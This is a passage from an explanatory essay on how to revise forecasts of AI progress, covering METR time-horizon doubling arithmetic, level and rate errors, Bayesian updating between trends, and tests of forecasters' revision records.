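|---|---|---|
| Level: the horizon started at 30 minutes | A horizon of 4 hours | 28 months |
| Rate: each doubling takes 5.3 months | A horizon of 4.8 hours | 32 months |
| Threshold: the monthly accounts need 16 hours | A horizon of 8 hours, but agents still fail at the job | 24 months, or 28 if she underrated the annual accounts too |
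| Link: the firm needed four months to switch | A horizon of 8 hours, and agents that pass trials but sit idle | 24 months, or 28 if the firm hesitates again |

After 12 months, a level error and a rate error look almost the same, because no current test can reliably distinguish a 4-hour horizon from a 4.8-hour one. To tell which error occurred, the forecaster needs an earlier reading taken in the same way. The true horizon is half the forecast throughout if the level was wrong, but starts equal to the forecast and gradually diverges from it if the rate was wrong.

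Real misses include all four kinds of error. AI 2027's miss on research uplift was mainly a level error. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that the starting estimate was too high. Forecasters such as Ryan Greenblatt made a rate error in the other direction, expecting much less acceleration than METR found when it concluded that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Kokotajlo corrected a threshold error when he lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need.

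The link matters most for forecasts about jobs and offices. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued, in response to Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour result, that a new record won't by itself persuade large American companies to let agents take charge. If slow adoption caused a miss, the forecaster should add time for adoption and keep the doubling time unchanged.

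### Turning a horizon into a date

When the milestone is a time horizon, one formula combines the first three guesses:

T = d × log2(H / h)

T is the time left, d is the doubling time, h is the current horizon and H is the required horizon. The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. T does not include any delay in adoption.

The best public models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's extended suite. If a milestone requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, the horizon must grow 50-fold, which is 5.64 doublings. That would take about 20 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and about 40 months if each takes seven.

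Suppose agents' horizon is 33 times shorter on real work than on the benchmark, which is the gap Naam found at OpenAI. The forecaster then has to add log2(33), or 5.04, doublings, which take 18 months at the fast rate and 35 at the slow one. At a 50% success rate, the gap is smaller, about 18-fold, and would add 15 or 29 months.

The table compares the two kinds of error for three milestones, starting from 40 hours:

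| Horizon required | Original forecast, doubling every 3.6 months | Level 33 times too high | True doubling time of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 7 months | 26 months | 14 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 20 months | 38 months | 40 months |
| 10,000 hours (five working years) | 29 months | 47 months | 56 months |

The level error adds 18 months in every row. The rate error stretches the whole timeline, so it adds seven months to the nearest milestone and 27 to the most distant. In this example, the two errors add the same delay at a horizon of about 1,600 hours. The level error therefore matters more when planning for next year, and the rate error when planning for the 2030s.

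Correcting a rate error can also shorten a timeline. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, and if the speedup also applies to time horizons, the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.5 and the wait falls from 40 months to 20.

The formula uses only the ratio of H to h, so a forecaster can easily count the same gap twice. She might divide the current horizon by 33 because real work is messier than a benchmark, then multiply the required horizon by 33 for the same reason. That would add ten doublings instead of five, or three years instead of 18 months at the fast rate.

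As Naam accepts, exponential growth can close a large gap, since even a 100-fold difference is only about seven doublings. But if he is right that the gap is also growing, the delay will grow rather than stay at 18 months for as long as the two rates differ.

The same distinction matters for AI 2027. Dividing the scenario's remaining time by a pace multiplier treats the whole miss as a rate error. At 65% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would come in June 2029, 51 months after publication instead of 33. But nine months after publication, the world was only 3.1 months behind the scenario. If the cause was a level error, that gap would stay the same, and superintelligence would come in about April 2028.

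The later figure of 75% allows a rough test of whether the miss reflects a steady slower pace or a fixed delay. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the world was 3.8 months behind after 15 months. A steady 65% pace would have put it 5.3 months behind, and a fixed delay would have left it 3.1 months behind. The result is closer to a fixed delay, though the 65% figure came from a full grading and the 75% figure from a preliminary analysis. An error in the level of research uplift could still lengthen the delay, because the scenario's later progress depends on that uplift.

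### Choosing between a fast and a slow trend

A forecaster often can't say which doubling time is right, but she can give each a probability and update it when new data arrive. Suppose she gives even odds to a fast trend that doubles every 3.6 months and a slow one that doubles every seven months. Over the next seven months, the fast trend would produce 1.94 doublings and the slow trend one.

She then needs to know how well each trend fits the growth she observes. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, the fit is proportional to

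exp(−(g − m)² / 2s²)

where g is the observed growth in doublings, m is the growth the trend predicts, and s is the typical size of the error. She assumes that s is 0.5 doublings.

She uses the success rates that OpenAI published for its research agents in March and October 2026. According to the curve fitted to them, the 50% horizon grew by 1.4 doublings and the 80% horizon by 0.37.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
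|---|---|---|
| Observed growth | 1.4 doublings | 0.37 doublings |
| Fit of the fast trend | 0.55 | 0.007 |
| Fit of the slow trend | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| New probability of the slow trend | 57% | 98% |

The last row is the slow trend's share of the total fit, for example 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.55) = 57%. Both columns describe the same agents over the same months, but because they use different success rates, one changes her view only slightly and the other makes her almost certain that progress is slow.

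Even a single release can look like an acceleration or a standstill, depending on the success rate a forecaster uses. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but The Decoder reported that its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. A forecaster should choose the success rate before she sees the data, based on how serious a failure would be in the work she is forecasting.

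The 98% probability of the slow trend is also too high. The 80% horizon is so sensitive to small changes in October's success rates that an error of one doubling is more realistic, and assuming that error lowers the probability to 74%. METR's own measurements can be nearly as rough. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, which implies a typical error of about 0.9 doublings.

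Both trends may also be wrong. Growth of 0.37 doublings in seven months is low even for the slow trend and exactly fits a doubling time of 19 months. If she had initially given all three trends equal odds, with an error of 0.5, the 19-month trend would now have a probability of 69%. But a trend chosen after seeing the data always fits well. If she thinks she would have given the 19-month trend only a 10% chance beforehand, its probability rises to 33%, and the seven-month trend is still the most likely, at 66%.

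She should also avoid averaging the two trends into one date. With a 57% probability on the slow trend, the average wait for the 2,000-hour milestone is 31 months, which neither trend predicts. A forecast of 20 months (43%) or 40 months (57%) is more informative.

### When the year ends and nothing has happened

Many milestones either arrive or don't, with no horizon to measure along the way. Suppose that in January 2025 a forecaster spreads her probability for such a milestone over the coming years, with 40% on 2025, and the year ends without it. If she has learned nothing else, she removes 2025 and divides the probabilities for the later years by 0.6, so that they add up to 100% again.

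| Year of arrival | Forecast in January 2025 | Forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 40% | |
| 2026 | 30% | 50% |
| 2027 | 15% | 25% |
| Later | 15% | 25% |

She now gives a 50% chance of arrival in 2026, up from 30%, although her expected date has moved later. If "later" means 2030 on average, the expected date goes from 2026.35 to 2027.25, a delay of about 11 months. Her median moves eight months, from about the end of April 2026 to the end of December. Critics can correctly call this a slip, but she can reply that the median date was 16 months away a year ago and is only 12 months away now.

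Cutting the 50% further because the optimists were wrong would count the miss twice, since the 50% already reflects reduced confidence in the early view. Suppose her forecast was an even mixture of an early view, with 70% on 2025 and 25% on 2026, and a late view, with 10% on 2025 and 35% on 2026. The miss raises the weight of the late view from 50% to 75%. The chance of arrival in 2026 is now 25/30, or 83%, under the early view and 35/90, or 39%, under the late view. The weighted average is again 50%.

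However, a year in AI always brings evidence beyond the miss itself. If agents ended 2025 well short of the milestone, she might judge that this was twice as likely if the milestone is due in 2027 or later as if it is due in 2026. She would then double the weights on 2027 and "later", which leaves 2026, 2027 and "later" with a third each. The chance for 2026 would fall from 50% to 33%, still slightly above the original 30%.

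A forecast can also move slowly in one direction for years as time passes without the event. A comment on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* gives the example of an event with a 50% chance of happening, spread evenly over the next ten years. The probability falls by an average of about 0.1 percentage points a week until the event happens, and jumps to 100% if it does.

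*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* argues that such a drift can be rational, even if it looks stubborn, because the many small moves one way balance a small chance of a large move the other way. A reader comments that drift can also come from counting the same evidence repeatedly, as when several people announce that they have changed their minds for one shared reason. In that case the forecaster should undo part of her change. To tell the cases apart, she can ask which event would have moved her sharply in the opposite direction. If she can't name one, her drift probably isn't the rational kind.

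### Tests of a record of revisions

Outsiders can test how well someone revises forecasts, even before the outcome is known. In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the economist William Nordhaus calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available at the time. A forecaster who can tell that her forecast will move earlier next month should move it today, so her past revisions should not predict later ones.

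In practice, forecasters tend to revise in the same direction as before. Nordhaus found this pattern in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. As he explains in a 1985 working paper, his method follows successive forecasts of one fixed event, which is also how forecasters revise the date of an AI milestone. In a study of about 1,200 revisions, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) found that forecasters absorbed news slowly and seemed to dislike large, rapid changes, perhaps because these look inconsistent.

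A crude version of the test is to count how often a revision goes in the same direction as the one before. Twenty revisions form 19 consecutive pairs. If each direction were equally likely, 14 or more pairs would match only about 3% of the time. This count is unfair to a forecaster waiting for an event, because she will make many small revisions in the same direction, so the sizes of the revisions matter too. The AI Futures Project has published only four rounds of revisions since April 2025 and has changed its milestone along the way, which leaves far too little evidence to judge its forecasts this way.

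The complaint by thezvi that forecasters should have revised their forecasts before METR's report on Anthropic is a version of Nordhaus's test. It applies less to forecasters who had reason to distrust Anthropic's own figures.

A second test asks whether a forecaster changes her mind too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare two quantities:

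- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability.
- Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero once the answer is known.

For a rational forecaster, expected movement (the sum of squared changes in probability) equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For example, the probability that two fair coins both land heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the starting uncertainty.

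Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% on whether a milestone will arrive by the end of the year, then moves to 70%, 40%, 65%, 35% and finally zero. Her movement is 0.405 and her initial uncertainty was 0.25, so she moved 62% more than expected. A single question proves little, because a rational forecaster will sometimes get a run of conflicting news. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only when total movement is at least 3, which means about 12 settled questions if each starts near 50%.

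They applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People may overreact to some kinds of news and underreact to others, which could reconcile this result with Nordhaus's finding that forecasters react too slowly. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) used an experiment and data from betting and financial markets to show that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence.

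AI forecasters get plenty of weak evidence, such as a single new model's time horizon, however dramatic it looks on a chart. A dozen models on the same trend, or a deadline that passes with the milestone still far off, is stronger evidence, and forecasters usually revise too little in response to it.

Neither test applies exactly to medians, the dates that forecasters publish most often. Suppose someone gives a 51% chance that a milestone will arrive in 2027 and a 49% chance that it will arrive in 2035. Her median is 2027. If a little bad news leads her to move two percentage points from 2027 to 2035, her median jumps eight years to 2035, although her beliefs have hardly changed. The fast and slow trends above produce this kind of forecast, with two separate peaks.

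Expected dates, by contrast, should not move in a predictable direction on average. In the earlier example, the forecaster had a 40% chance of seeing the milestone in 2025 and a 60% chance of moving her expected date to 2027.25. The weighted average of the two is 2026.35, which is where she began. But Augenblick and Rabin show that even a wildly swinging series of expected values can be rational. Their test works for probabilities because these must stay between zero and 100%, while a date can be arbitrarily far away.

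Forecasters who want others to be able to check their revisions should publish the probability of arrival by a few fixed dates, such as the end of 2027 and the end of 2030, along with the median.

### Excuses and scoring errors

A forecaster can know this arithmetic and still avoid using it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored political experts' predictions for about two decades, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) how they defended their views after a miss. They claimed, for example, that they had been almost right or that only the timing was off.

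The first excuse, that the forecast was almost right, can be true. A predicted score of 88% is close to an actual score of 81%, or at least closer than a prediction of 99% would have been. But a forecaster who excuses a miss by three points should also give up the credit for a success by three points. Most people remember only the narrow misses. Scoring forecasts by their distance from the outcome counts both in the same way and makes the excuse unnecessary.

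The defense that only the timing was off is weaker for a dated forecast, because the date was most of what the forecaster claimed. It is especially weak for a quantity that grows exponentially. If a time horizon doubles every four months and reaches the forecast value a year late, it was only an eighth of that value on the forecast date. Still, a late arrival is better evidence for her theory than no arrival. A forecaster who uses this defense should give a new date and a probability, and explain which of the four guesses she has changed, because otherwise she can repeat the defense every year.

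Some forecasters change the milestone instead. This can be sensible if a better definition becomes available or the old benchmark stops being useful. It becomes an excuse when the new milestone replaces the old one before anyone has scored the old one. Amodei's forecast about 90% of code sounded much better once it covered only Anthropic. A forecaster who switches should keep updating the forecast for the old milestone until its deadline and score the two separately.

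One-sided updating is hard to notice because each step seems reasonable. A forecaster shortens her timeline after a new record but dismisses a disappointing model as one company's problem. To avoid this, she can write down before each result what would shorten her timeline and what would lengthen it. On average, the possible changes have to cancel out. For example, if she gives a milestone a 20% chance, she can't consistently believe that she will more likely than not end up at 40% or above. Even if she dropped to zero in every other case, her present probability would have to be above 20%.

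The last error is to score a set of forecasts before their window closes. Suppose a forecaster makes 20 predictions for a calendar year, each with a 50% chance of coming true, and the events are equally likely to happen in any month. By the end of June, about five of the events have happened and 15 forecasts are still open. If she counts only the settled forecasts, her success rate is 100%. If she counts the open ones as failures, it is 25%. By the end of December it will be about 50%, as she predicted.

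Revising a forecast early is a good habit. When Ajeya Cotra revised her 24-hour forecast on Planned Obsolescence after five weeks, she left the old number on record next to the new one, so readers can score both at the end of the year.

### A checklist for the next revision

1. Wait until the window closes before scoring, and use the original wording, measure and success rate.
2. Decide whether the level, the rate, the threshold or the link to actual use was wrong. Look for at least two readings taken in the same way.
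3. Recalculate the date with T = d × log2(H / h), and add time for adoption separately. Don't count one gap twice.
4. If two rates are plausible, update the odds between them with a realistic measurement error, and publish both dates.
5. If nothing happened, remove the time that has passed and rescale the rest. Then account for any other news.
6. Publish probabilities for fixed dates next to the median, and keep every old version.
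7. Before the next result comes in, write down what would move the forecast earlier and what would move it later.
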